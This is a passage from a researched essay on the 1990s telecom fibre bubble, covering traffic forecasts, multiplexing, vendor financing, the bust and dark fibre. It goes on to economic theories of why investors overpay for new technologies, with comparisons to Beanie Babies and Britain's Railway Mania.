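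UUNET's claims from 1998 to 2000 were also easy to misread, because they were mostly about the capacity of its network, not the traffic on it. O'Dell wrote in late 2000 that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold. A listener who missed the distinction would take the growth in capacity as proof of demand.

The industry's second mistake was applying the internet's growth rate to the whole network. Odlyzko estimated that the internet used only about 10 per cent of American long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private corporate lines and similar services used 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent a year, while telephone calls used the other 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent a year. Over four years, these rates would multiply the bandwidth used by the internet by 16, by private lines and similar services by 3.8, and by calls by 1.5, but the total by only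 4. Galbi also found in *Growth in the "New Economy"* that internet traffic was too small at that stage to change the total much.

If the internet portion of demand had really doubled every 100 days, total demand would have grown nearly 2,500-fold in those four years. The capacity of American long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold, so to anyone who believed the claim, even this enormous buildout was about five times too small.

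### How one fibre came to do the work of hundreds

Most of that 500-fold increase came from wavelength-division multiplexing, a way of sending many signals down one fibre at the same time, which accounted for a factor of 100. The rest came from laying cable. American companies multiplied their long-distance fibre by about five between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001.

Before wavelength-division multiplexing, a fibre carried one stream of data on light of one wavelength, or colour. With multiplexing, lasers produce light at slightly different wavelengths, each carrying its own stream. A device at one end combines them into a single beam, and a device at the other end separates them. Light fades over long distances, but an optical amplifier can boost all the wavelengths together, so the operator does not need separate electronics for each one along the route.

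The first commercial systems appeared in 1996. At that time the busiest routes carried 2.5 gigabits (billion bits) per second on each fibre. With 16 wavelengths at that speed, the same fibre could carry 40. In 1998 Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, promised a system with 40 wavelengths at 10 gigabits each, and by 2002 a system with 80 could carry 800 gigabits per second, or 320 times the original figure. All the traffic on American internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, less than half of what that one fibre could take. (No network could really use one fibre for everything, because the traffic goes to different places, varies through the day and needs backup routes.)

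Multiplexing works on fibre already in the ground, so a company with an old network could increase its capacity by adding equipment at the ends and along the route. A newcomer that had dug a trench across the country, expecting fibre to be scarce, now had to compete with all the fibre its rivals had already laid.

A builder could have a good traffic forecast and still fail. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, found that Global Crossing, which built undersea cables and later networks on land, had assumed that traffic would grow by 100 per cent a year, while the rest of the industry talked of 1,000 per cent. Global Crossing still went bankrupt. The false claim of 1,000 per cent growth did a lot to raise money for fibre, but at least one of the largest builders overbuilt without relying on it.

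### Suppliers who lent to their own customers

Many of the new carriers had little income, so the companies selling them equipment lent them money to buy it. Suppose a supplier lends a carrier $100, which the carrier spends on equipment that cost the supplier $60 to make. The supplier reports $100 in revenue and $40 in profit, although the only cash it has received is its own. If the carrier then fails and the supplier recovers only $14, the supplier has lost $46. Until the carrier fails, the supplier's accounts and share price make demand look strong.

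Lucent's loans to Winstar, a company building a broadband network, show how this worked and how it could go wrong. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the history in *In Re: Winstar Comm* (2009). In October 1998 Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. In return Winstar had to buy at least 65 per cent of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70 per cent after that, or pay a surcharge. In May 2000 Winstar repaid about $1.2 billion with money from banks and other investors, and Lucent immediately opened a second credit line to keep its customer.

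By then, the bankruptcy court found, Lucent was treating Winstar as "a captive buyer". It threatened to stop lending unless Winstar bought more, often at the end of a quarter, when the sales would improve Lucent's results. Winstar paid for equipment it did not yet need or never needed, and some of it stayed in Lucent's buildings. When the German manufacturer Siemens lent Winstar $200 million in late 2000, Lucent insisted on taking the proceeds, about $188 million. Winstar filed for bankruptcy four months later, and the courts eventually ordered Lucent to return the money.

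The SEC, the American markets regulator, separately accused Lucent employees of hiding side agreements with customers so that the company could record revenue too early. Most vendor financing involved no such deception. Suppliers in many industries lend to sound customers, earning interest and making a sale. In telecom, though, the suppliers and the companies they lent to had based their plans on the same traffic forecasts, so the loans went bad just as new orders stopped.

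eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported that Lucent committed $5.7 billion in credit to customers in 2000, and that its Canadian rival Nortel had commitments of $4.1 billion at the end of that year. Other counts differ, and the investor Tomasz Tunguz gives $8.1 billion for Lucent, partly because the companies reported such loans in so many ways. One of Nortel's borrowers, NETtel, received $150 million in credit and went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for its assets was $21.4 million, about 14 cents for each dollar of that credit. Lucent also had to compete with its own past sales. eWeek's *Defaults Still Haunt Lucent* described equipment from a failed customer, Jato, coming back onto the market after Lucent had already booked it as sold.

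### Orders that were not demand

Shortages misled the suppliers as well. In 2000 customers of Cisco, the leading maker of the routers that direct internet traffic, faced long waits for deliveries. If 20 carriers each needed 100 routers but expected to receive only half of what they ordered, each would order 200, or order 100 from each of two distributors. Cisco would then have orders for 4,000 routers from customers who needed 2,000, and it would promise to buy parts for all of them. When deliveries sped up, the carriers would cancel the extra orders, and demand would appear to halve even though they needed as many routers as before.

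By early 2001 many of Cisco's customers needed less equipment or had run out of money to pay for it. Cisco's sales fell by about 30 per cent in a single quarter, to $4.7 billion, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of inventory, mostly parts it no longer expected to use. Buyers had partly caused the earlier equipment shortage themselves, as Beanie Baby speculators did when they emptied the shops. The speculators hoped to resell what they bought, whereas carriers ordered twice to be sure of getting enough equipment for their own networks. Even so, the duplicate orders distorted the figures that everyone else was using to judge demand.

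### The bust

Shares in fibre-equipment makers rose faster than those of most internet firms. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, rose almost ninefold in 1999 and reached a market value of $181 billion in the summer of 2000. That July it agreed to buy a rival, SDL, with shares then worth $41 billion. Those shares were worth $13.5 billion when the deal closed in February 2001. Nortel shares worth $1,000 in September 2000 were worth $72 a year later. Lucent's revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, according to Tunguz, though part of that drop came from businesses it had spun off.

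More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM. Global Crossing failed that January with $12 billion in debt. WorldCom followed in July, after the discovery of about $11 billion in accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. Noam (2006) wrote that the industry worldwide had accumulated more than $1 trillion in debt, its shares had lost $4 trillion in value and its capital investment had fallen by half.

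The equipment and labour that went into things nobody needed are a better guide to the waste than the $4 trillion fall in share prices. In 2002, the market analyst John Ryan estimated that network operators had spent tens of billions of dollars on unneeded equipment between 1999 and 2001. His estimate leaves out the cost of digging trenches, so the full waste was larger, but probably still a small fraction of the $4 trillion.

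Meanwhile, customers paid much less for bandwidth. William Norton, who spent many years surveying network operators about their prices, put the cost of connecting to the internet's backbone in 1998 at about $1,200 a month for each megabit (million bits) per second. Odlyzko put it at about $150 by late 2002, a fall of almost 90 per cent.

The best-known figure from the bust is the share of fibre that was dark, or unused. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, writes that 85 to 95 per cent of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash, but gives no source. Around the end of 2002, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that about 10 per cent of fibres carried traffic, which looks consistent with Smith's range, and that only about 10 per cent of the available wavelengths on those fibres were in use. By these estimates, American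 companies were using about 1 per cent of what their long-distance fibre could have carried with a full set of equipment.

A company that left a fibre dark avoided most of the cost of using it, because glass was cheap and the expensive lasers and amplifiers could be added later, a few at a time. So neither figure above means that 90 or 99 per cent of the money was wasted. Shing Yin, an analyst at the consulting firm RHK, made a more telling estimate, that traffic filled 5 to 15 per cent of the backbone capacity that was fully equipped and ready to use. Even a well-run network needs a good deal of spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, but this was more than it would need.

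The glut also varied by route. Operators were using about 22 per cent of the potential capacity under the Atlantic and 19 per cent under the Pacific, but less than 4 per cent on undersea routes within Asia. The local networks that connect homes and offices often had too little capacity.

### Who took over the networks

Buyers picked up many of the failed networks for a small part of what they had cost. The telephone company IDT bought Winstar's assets in late 2001 in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Shuts Down IDT Suit Over $42.5M Winstar Deal* identifies as a $42.5 million purchase. Winstar had raised about $2.6 billion from shareholders and bondholders alone, so the price came to less than 2 cents on the dollar. (IDT later sued over how the seller's side had described the assets, and lost, so even this may not have been a bargain.)

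The larger fibre networks found buyers too. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of Global Crossing when it emerged from bankruptcy in December 2003, and Level 3 bought the whole company in 2011. The Indian carrier VSNL agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost the American conglomerate Tyco well over $2 billion to build. In each case a telecom company kept running the network and selling capacity on it. The new owners had much less debt to repay, so they could survive at prices that had ruined the builders.

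Filling the fibre took far longer than buying it. According to Communications of the ACM, companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade, so the cables from the boom must have carried much of the growth in traffic, but many strands stayed unused. If a network uses 1 per cent of its potential, its traffic must grow 100-fold to fill it. That takes less than seven years if traffic doubles annually, but about 25 years if it grows by 20 per cent a year. Growth has slowed towards the lower rate. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) found that traffic through internet exchange points, where networks pass data to one another, grew by 23.4 per cent in 2023 and 16.9 per cent in 2024. Better lasers have also kept increasing how much each fibre can carry, so some strands from the 1990s may never be needed.

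### Did cheap dark fibre make later internet services possible?

In a popular account of the bust, things turned out well. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*, for example, argues that because the builders went bankrupt, their fibre "basically existed for free", which allowed today's internet to be effectively free too. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* credits the leftover capacity with carrying Netflix, Zoom and business cloud services.

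Much of this is true. The cables did carry later traffic, and companies that needed more capacity between cities could light another strand of fiber without digging another trench. But the costs at the time give three reasons to doubt that those services depended on a glut.

Long-distance transport was already a small part of the cost of an internet connection. Odlyzko calculated in 2002 that a home broadband user needed about $3 a month of backbone capacity, and that carrying all the traffic on American backbones cost about $2 billion a year, compared with a business market for internet connections worth about $15 billion. Almost all the rest of the cost was in the wires and equipment nearest the customer.

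Video was different because it uses much more data. Suppose each film needs 1 megabit per second and one subscriber in ten is watching at the busiest hour. At $150 per megabit, the backbone capacity would cost $15 a month for every subscriber, probably too much for a mass-market service. By 2010 Norton's price was about $5, and the same capacity would cost 50 cents. Streaming needed that fall in price, but cheaper electronics and competition probably did more than spare fibre to cause it. In 2002, when capacity still cost $150, Odlyzko was already advising people to think of long-distance fibre as a free resource, so most of that price must have covered other things, such as routers, lasers, staff and profit. Video companies also learned to store copies of popular films close to viewers, which reduced the need for long-distance capacity.

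Multiplexing would have supplied a great deal of capacity without the extra cables. If demand doubles every year, five times as much fibre provides a little over two years of growth, while a 100-fold gain from multiplexing provides more than six. On these figures, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could have met average demand until about the middle of the next decade if operators had installed new equipment. Some routes would have run out much sooner. The boom also helped pay to develop that equipment, so the contributions of extra fibre and multiplexing are not fully separate.

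The popular account overstates how much bankruptcies lowered the price of capacity. A company cannot recover the money it spent on a cable by leaving it idle, so when many rivals serve the same route, even a solvent company will sell capacity at any price above its operating cost. The newcomers' main contribution may have been competition. Without them, the few companies that owned the older fibre could have used multiplexing to carry far more traffic and kept much of the saving as profit.

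None of the spare long-distance cable reached people's homes. In *Internet growth myths* (2001), Odlyzko predicted that the "last mile" to the customer would limit the internet's growth more than any shortage of fibre between cities. Most early home broadband ran over telephone wires and television cables that predated the boom, and their owners had to pay separately to upgrade them.

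## Why do investors overpay for technologies that turn out to matter?

Many of the people who paid for the fibre networks lost their money, even though they were right that internet traffic would keep growing. Economists have several explanations for such losses. Investors may have learned something that nobody could have known earlier, or disagreed so widely that only the optimists affected the price. They may have knowingly stayed in an overpriced market, or competed for profits that only a few of them could earn. Beanie Babies are a good check on all of these explanations because a plush toy has no productivity to learn about.

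### Learning about a new technology

Investors may not have overpaid. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which share prices in a new industry soar and then collapse even though everyone reasons correctly.

The model begins with an invention that might raise the economy's productivity or lower it. Converting the whole economy at once would be too risky, so a few small firms try the invention first and everyone watches their results. After some years, society decides whether to convert the rest of the economy, which is expensive and irreversible. With the paper's baseline numbers, conversion is worthwhile only if the expected gain reaches nearly 4 percentage points, on an average productivity of about 12 per cent. Most of that required gain is there to cover the risk that the estimate is wrong.

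Shares in the small firms start out expensive, partly because uncertainty adds to their value. The share in the earlier examples will pay $4 next year, and investors require a return of 8 per cent a year. If its payments are certain to grow by 4 per cent a year, it is worth $100. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent, it will turn out to be worth either $67 or $200, an average of about $133. If good results then convince everyone that growth will be 6 per cent, the price rises to $200.

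Those same good results make it likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. While only a few small firms use an invention, its failure would hardly affect anyone's total wealth, so investors ask for little extra return. Once every industry depends on it, a disappointment would hurt all their investments together, so they require more. If widespread adoption raises the required return on the share from 8 to 10 per cent, its price falls from $200 back to $100, even though everyone still expects growth of 6 per cent.

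Investors in the model do not expect this fall because they do not know which inventions will succeed. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, and only about 2 per cent ended in adoption. In those, the new firms' shares typically rose and then fell for about five years. Across all 50,000, investors earned the return they had expected. People who study railways and the internet but not airships see only the histories that contain a boom and a bust.

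The paper's main evidence is a rise in beta, which measures how far a group of shares tends to move when the rest of the market moves by 1 per cent. Beta should rise as a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy. The beta of the Nasdaq, where most technology shares trade, doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Nasdaq shares fell from 8.5 times the companies' book value to 3.2 times in 2.7 years, a drop of 5.3. A version of the model with a six-year wait for adoption produces a drop of 4.5 over the same length of time. American productivity growth also picked up after 2002, as it should have if companies had by then widely adopted the internet.

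American railways before the Civil War show a similar pattern. Their beta rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, around the time the first railway bridge crossed the Mississippi. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railway shares fell by 58 per cent and other shares by 34 per cent. These figures are uncertain because usable returns exist for at most five railway companies in any month before 1848. A banking panic also struck in 1857, though Pástor and Veronesi cite research showing that shares had begun to fall months earlier.

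The model's timing is harder to test because there is no recorded date for the economy's adoption of the internet. Pástor and Veronesi place it in 2002, largely because prices bottomed and beta peaked then. They acknowledge that they are testing the model and the date together.

The Nasdaq as a whole also fits the model better than internet companies do. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites an estimate of what it would have taken to justify internet share prices at their peak. Several hundred companies would on average have had to grow faster than some of the fastest-growing individual firms in history, and investors would have had to accept a return of zero for decades. Uncertainty can justify high prices, but it is hard to see how it could justify prices that high.

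The model cannot explain dark fibre either, because its investors put only negligible sums into the new technology while they learn. Pástor and Veronesi accept that companies overbuilt in the 1990s and that irrationality may have contributed. On his blog econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein calls their paper perhaps the best academic explanation of an AI bubble, arguing that it can be rational to invest large amounts in a technology before its value is clear. But the rational investors in the paper run small trials and wait.

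The learning model can explain why Beanie Baby prices rose, but not why they fell. Nobody knew in 1996 how popular the toys would become, so good news about their popularity could sensibly have raised prices. But the toys were never going to become important to the whole economy, so their risk could not spread through it and lead investors to require a higher return.

### Disagreement and the right to resell

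Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller pointed out that when short selling is impossible, pessimists can only stay away, so optimists set the price.

*Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) gives a formula for how much disagreement raises a share's price when nobody can sell short. Suppose investors expect a share to pay out $100 on average, and it would sell for $90 if everyone could bet for or against it, with the $10 difference compensating buyers for risk. If estimates are spread evenly from $10 to $190 and nobody can sell short, the formula gives a price of $130, even though the average estimate is still $100.

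The chance to resell can push the price beyond what even the optimists think the asset is worth. In the first section's simple example, with one resale, excitable and stolid investors paid $60 for an asset that they all valued at $50. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) analyzes a market where trading never stops.

In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each year, and all investors value a dollar due next year at 75 cents today. Two groups of investors see the same dividend record but interpret it differently. The first group expects reversals, and puts the chance of a dividend at one half after a year without one and one third after a year with one. The second group expects streaks, and puts those chances at one third and three quarters.

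The streak believers value the share more highly in every year, at $1.45 after a year without a dividend and $1.91 after a year with one. But an investor who expects reversals could buy it for $1.45 after a year without a dividend, collect the next dividend and then sell to a streak believer for $1.91. That plan is worth $1.75 to investors who expect reversals, so they bid the price up to $1.75. Streak believers can now sell at that price after a year without a dividend, which raises the share's value to them after a year with one from $1.91 to $2.03. Each round of bidding adds less than the one before. QuantEcon's lecture notes *Asset Pricing III* give the prices at which the bidding stops.

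| Last year's dividend | Worth keeping for ever, to those who expect reversals | Worth keeping for ever, to streak believers | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

In both rows, the market price is higher than any investor thinks the dividends are worth. Every share also changes hands whenever a good year follows a bad one or a bad year follows a good one, so high prices and heavy trading occur together. In an ordinary rational bubble, investors all have the same beliefs, so they have no particular reason to trade.

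These prices depend on each group having enough money to buy all the shares. If the more hopeful group runs short, the other group has to hold some, and the price drops to $1.00 in both good and bad years. A large new supply of shares or a cutoff of credit can cause this.

Harrison and Kreps did not explain why people who see the same facts would keep disagreeing. Scheinkman and Xiong attribute this to overconfidence. In their model, two groups watch the same news sources, but each trusts a different one too much, so their forecasts repeatedly cross, and they trade each time.

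Dot-com shares fit this account. *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) reports that internet companies made up 6 per cent of the value of American shares in early 2000 but 20 per cent of the trading. Their shares were also harder to borrow. Investors can use options to copy a share's payoff, and internet shares cost more than their copies in 36 per cent of the cases examined, compared with 24 per cent for other companies' shares. Such gaps last only when investors cannot easily sell the share and buy the copy.

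The best evidence comes from lockups, agreements that stop founders and early backers from selling for some months after a company goes public. When a lockup ends, these insiders, who may be less optimistic, can sell for the first time. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares then fell by as much as 33 per cent relative to the market over six months. They think the unusually large number of lockups that ended during 2000 helped burst the bubble. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, showed that disagreement can cause such a drop even though everyone knows the date in advance, because investors misjudge how much insiders will sell.

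Selling internet shares short cost only slightly more than shorting other shares. Short sellers earn interest on the cash they leave with the share's lender, and they earn less when the share is hard to borrow. For the typical internet share, the interest rate was only about half a percentage point a year lower than for other shares, which would not deter anyone who expected the price to halve. The risk of selling short too early probably deterred more people, since internet share prices moved about twice as much from day to day as those of other shares.

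Disagreement explains a good deal about Beanie Babies. The toys were hard to borrow and sell short, so sceptics could do little except refuse to buy. Collectors disagreed about which designs would stay rare, the toys changed hands constantly, and Ty kept adding to the supply until the enthusiasts could not absorb it. But in Harrison and Kreps's example, the market price is never higher than it would be if everyone always held the more optimistic of the two views. By that logic, Stripes the tiger could sell for $250 only if somebody believed it was worth about $250 to keep. A few devoted collectors may have believed that. Most buyers seem to have been counting on selling to someone else, which is closer to a self-fulfilling bubble or a mistake about what collectors would want.

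### Staying in an overpriced market

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why professional investors may hold a share they know is overpriced. In its model, the share price rises quickly at first for good reasons. At some unknown moment those reasons no longer justify further rises, but enthusiastic amateurs keep pushing the price up. Professionals discover this one after another, and none of them knows how many others already know. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold.

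Suppose the professionals fall into ten equal groups, and one group a month finds out that the price is too high. The price collapses once half of them have sold. If each group waits six months before selling, the fifth group sells in the eleventh month and the price collapses. By then, every professional has known about the overpricing for at least a month. If they had all found out on the same day, each would have tried to sell just before the others, and the bubble would have ended at once.

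Holding an overpriced share can be a sensible bet. Suppose the share gains 20 per cent a year while the bubble lasts, other investments pay 5 per cent, and a crash would cut the share's price by 30 per cent. Holding for another year is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below 30 per cent. The possible loss grows with the bubble, and once a crash would halve the price, the chance must be below about 21 per cent. Even news that contains little information can set off a crash, because investors can all treat it as a signal to sell.

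Two well-known fund managers had to decide in the late 1990s whether to own technology shares they thought were overvalued. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management considered them absurdly expensive and refused to buy them, and his fund closed before the bubble burst because its returns had fallen so far behind. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, owned them anyway. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses, explaining, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

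Many other hedge fund managers also bought technology shares, as Druckenmiller did. Brunnermeier and Nagel studied the share holdings that 53 managers reported to regulators from 1998 to 2000. Expensive technology shares made up a larger proportion of the funds' holdings than of the market, and the gap was widest in September 1999, six months before the market peaked. The funds also tended to sell each share before it fell, and their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter. They had no such success with other kinds of shares, so they probably understood something about this particular boom.

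The managers did not have to report short positions, but their funds' returns suggest that they had not offset these holdings with opposing bets. They also could not have burst the bubble alone, since together they reported about $50 billion of shares at the end of 1999, when the companies on the Nasdaq were worth more than $5 trillion.

Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu (2011) found that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did from 1997 to March 2000. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily and individuals bought faster than before.

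This theory tries to explain why a bubble lasts and assumes that amateurs have already started it, but with that assumption it fits Beanie Babies. Some dealers surely knew that the prices were silly and kept stock because they expected to sell it before others did. The Chicago speculators whom TyCollector blames for the craze would be an extreme case. Resale prices had already been falling for months when Ty announced in August 1999 that it would stop making the toys, so the announcement doesn't seem to have been what got everyone to sell together. There is no record of what the dealers held from month to month, so nobody can check their timing as Brunnermeier and Nagel did for hedge funds.

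### Racing for a market that few can win

Companies can also build too much without anyone misjudging the technology or hoping to resell a share. For example, six firms might each spend $1.5 billion on a new service, knowing that one will win a market worth $10 billion and the rest will get nothing. With equal chances, each firm's expected prize is about $1.67 billion, so the bet is reasonable. Together they spend $9 billion to serve a market that one firm could have served for $1.5 billion, and five fail. An investor who owned all six would still make $1 billion.

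Firms can together spend more than a prize is worth if they do not know how many rivals they have. If twenty firms enter, each thinking it is one of six, they spend a total of $30 billion on a $10 billion prize. American telecom companies were in a similar position because they kept their traffic figures secret from one another.

Established firms may have to build just to keep the business they have. Suppose two companies each have a business worth $10 billion, and a new network costs $4 billion. If only one builds, it takes $6 billion of business from the other and ends up with $12 billion after paying for the network, leaving its rival with $4 billion. If both build, neither gains any business, and each is left with $6 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by building, whatever the other does, but both end up poorer than if neither had built.

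Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that large technology companies are in this position because falling behind in AI could destroy them, while spending too much would only cost them money. A race can explain a great deal of spending, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending. In the example, building stops being the better choice once it costs more than the $6 billion of business at stake.

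Racing to dominate a market also makes sense only if one company can dominate it. Most online auction trade went to eBay because sellers went where the buyers were. Fibre between two cities had no such advantage for the winner, since one company's strand carried data as well as another's. The carriers still raced as if the winner would own the market, then cut prices until almost none of them could repay their debts. *Technology Bubbles* (Krugman, 2025) describes a similar outcome in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, when enthusiasts were right that railways would transform the economy but wrong to expect matching profits for the companies that built them.

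The race to win a market helps explain why several companies were trying to build the site where people traded Beanie Babies. It explains almost nothing about the price of the toys themselves. Collectors did rush to the shops ahead of one another, but owning every bear would not have won anyone a market.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

In March 2000 the market valued 3Com at less than its own stake in Palm. Nothing investors might have learned about hand-held computers could justify that, but disagreement among investors combined with a shortage of shares to borrow easily explains it. This is strong evidence that learning about new technology does not fully explain the dot-com years. The price falls after lockups ended are similar evidence, because the end of a lockup is not news about whether a technology works.

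Shares in ordinary companies provide some evidence for the learning explanation. If an invention's risk spreads to the whole economy, shares in old industries should also become more volatile and lose value. The volatility of shares on the older American exchanges roughly doubled between 1997 and 2002, and their prices fell, though by much less than Nasdaq prices. Disagreement about internet companies would not by itself cause these changes. Pástor and Veronesi think that theories based on investors' errors are unlikely to explain the rise in beta. But a general loss of confidence could also have made all shares fall together, which weakens the evidence for learning.

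Disagreement is harder to tell apart from deliberately riding a bubble. Brunnermeier and Nagel argue that obstacles to short selling can explain why professionals did not bet against technology shares, but not why they bought them. That is true of Miller's version of the disagreement model, in which pessimists stay out of the market. But in Harrison and Kreps's example, the investors who expect reversals pay $1.85 for a share they think is worth $1.33 to keep, so sceptics could own shares under either explanation. Knowing whom they expected to sell to would help more. In the disagreement model, the next buyer may know as much as the seller but read the facts differently, whereas in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, professionals plan to leave the loss with someone who has not noticed that the shares are overpriced. The individuals who bought from institutions after March 2000 look more like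 the buyers in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

Companies racing their rivals to build can create too much capacity even when every share is fairly priced, so share prices are weak evidence of racing. The clearest evidence would be companies that forecast demand correctly and still built too much, as Global Crossing did.

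## Can an investment bubble leave society better off?

Some economists and technology writers argue that a bubble can do more good than harm if it pays for a new technology. Investors who overpay for railways or fibre lose money, but everyone else gets infrastructure that cautious investors would have built later or not at all. Whether society is better off overall depends on what people would have built without the bubble.

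Let V be the value of the new lines or networks to everyone who owns or uses them, and C the cost of the labour and materials that went into them. Let V₁ and C₁ stand for what happened with the bubble, V₀ and C₀ for what would have happened without it, and X for the damage the crash did to people outside the industry. The gain from the bubble is then

(V₁ − C₁) − (V₀ − C₀) − X

This sum leaves out the fall in share prices because earlier sellers received whatever late buyers overpaid. Someone who defends a bubble by pointing to railways that still run shows only that V₁ was large.

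### Why a mania might build things worth having

New ideas are easy to copy, so a company that spends heavily to prove one may have to share the market with rivals who did not. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, calls this the alchemist's fallacy. If someone learned to turn lead into gold, others would soon learn it too, and gold would become cheap. He cites William Nordhaus's estimate that American companies kept only 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with the rest going mostly to consumers. At that rate, an innovation worth $1 billion to society would bring its owner $37 million. If it cost $100 million to develop, a careful investor would turn it down, but an overexcited one might fund it.

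Nordhaus's figure is an average across the whole economy, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a third railway between the same two towns. But it explains why private investors could build too little in normal times, and why some overexcitement might then help.

The economist Carlota Perez built a theory of history around a similar idea in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. As Stratechery summarises it, the Industrial Revolution, railways, electricity and the car each went through the same sequence. In the installation phase, speculators pay for infrastructure that the new technology needs but often makes no financial sense. A crash then ruins many of them. In the deployment period that follows, businesses and households find uses for the infrastructure.

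Perez's examples are all technologies that succeeded, so a theory drawn from them will make bubbles look more productive than they usually are. The order of events also doesn't show that deployment needed a crash. American internet traffic doubled about once a year through both the telecom boom and the bust.

In their book *Boom*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber separate good bubbles from bad ones by what investors believe. In an inflection bubble, investors bet that the future will be very different from the past, as they did with Amazon and Yahoo in the 1990s. In a mean-reversion bubble, such as the one in subprime mortgages in the 2000s, they bet on small differences in the return from something familiar. Hobart and Huber think inflection bubbles do less harm and more lasting good, mainly because these bubbles get many people to work on parts of the same future at once. Internet providers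 and search engines made it sensible to open online shops, the shops bought advertising, and the advertising paid for free websites that gave people more reason to pay for internet access.

Stratechery adds that this kind of boom can leave inventions behind as well as equipment. In 1999, while Microsoft was competing with Netscape for the browser market, it added a feature to its browser that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. This feature later made it practical to run office software in a browser, which weakened Microsoft's hold on computing.

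The distinction between the two kinds of bubble helps less in judging a particular investment. The telecom boom was a clear example of an inflection bubble, and Jack Grubman's advice that bandwidth shares were good value at any price rested on the belief that the internet would change the economy. It did, but carriers still built far more than the economy could use. Hobart also told Stratechery that the book is "an exhortation", meant to make some readers quit their jobs and start something crazy, so it isn't an impartial assessment of harms and benefits.

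The economist Brad DeLong has a less flattering list. DeLong, in *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, names five things that typically occur together in a productive bubble:

- Con artists look for victims.
- True believers build capacity that nobody needs.
- Other builders lose money on projects that are still worthwhile for society, because the benefits go to people who don't pay for them.
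- Enthusiasm gets companies to start projects that make sense only if others start theirs too.
- Some businesses are simply profitable and would have been without a bubble.

He adds the risk of a financial crisis, which grows when companies borrow heavily or suppliers lend to their customers. The second and third items look the same to an investor because both lose money.

The fourth item can be profitable for everyone. Suppose a power station and an appliance factory cost $100 million each. If both are built, each will earn $130 million, but either one alone will earn only $40 million. If each owner expects the other to hold back, neither builds. If optimism persuades both to build, they end up $60 million better off in total, and their forecasts come true. But a high price for their shares would then be justified, so the example supports coordination more than overpricing. A contract between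 the two owners or a government guarantee could also get both projects built.

Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* objects that Hobart and Huber ignore how severe the busts were. American companies laid some 30,000 miles of railway track between 1865 and 1873 and created a continental market. Then Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed railways, failed, and the depression that followed lasted for the rest of the decade. After the dot-com crash, the American downturn was mild because the Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply, but Reuters blames those low rates for the housing boom that ended in the 2008 crisis. Blaming the dot-com bubble for a crisis eight years later is about as uncertain as crediting it with everything people later did on the internet.

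### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

The defenders' favourite example is the boom in British railway shares that peaked in the summer of 1845. A new railway needed an act of Parliament, and in 1846 Parliament passed more than 260 of them, for routes totalling 9,500 miles. Companies never built about a third of those routes, but the network still grew from about 2,240 miles in 1844 to some 6,600 by 1850. By then investors had paid in about £240 million of capital. Property Chronicle puts railway investment in 1847 alone at £44 million, and reports Odlyzko's finding that at the height of the mania private investors spent twice as much on railways as the country spent on its armed forces.

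The best-known index of railway share prices fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Reuters gives an average fall of 85 per cent by January 1850, but the index is probably more reliable. Charlotte Brontë and her sisters had put most of a small inheritance into one railway and lost much of it, and Charlotte wrote of very many people "deprived almost of their daily bread".

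Investors had relied on forecasts that were too hopeful about costs and revenues, and the margin for error was small. In 1844 a mile of railway had cost about £35,700 to build and brought in about £3,280 a year. If running costs took 40 per cent of that revenue, the owners earned 5.5 per cent on their money. A new line that cost a fifth more to build and brought in a third less revenue would have earned 3.1 per cent.

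Some of the railways duplicated one another. During an earlier boom, in the 1830s, the *Edinburgh Review* complained that two, three or four rival lines were starting at once between the same places. The historian Mark Casson later designed an alternative to the roughly 20,000-mile network that Britain had just before the First World War. According to Odlyzko's *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, Casson's design showed that a network 25 to 35 per cent shorter and cheaper could have replaced the real one. That would make 5,000 to 7,000 miles of railway unnecessary, and Odlyzko traces much of the inefficiency to the 1830s and 1840s.

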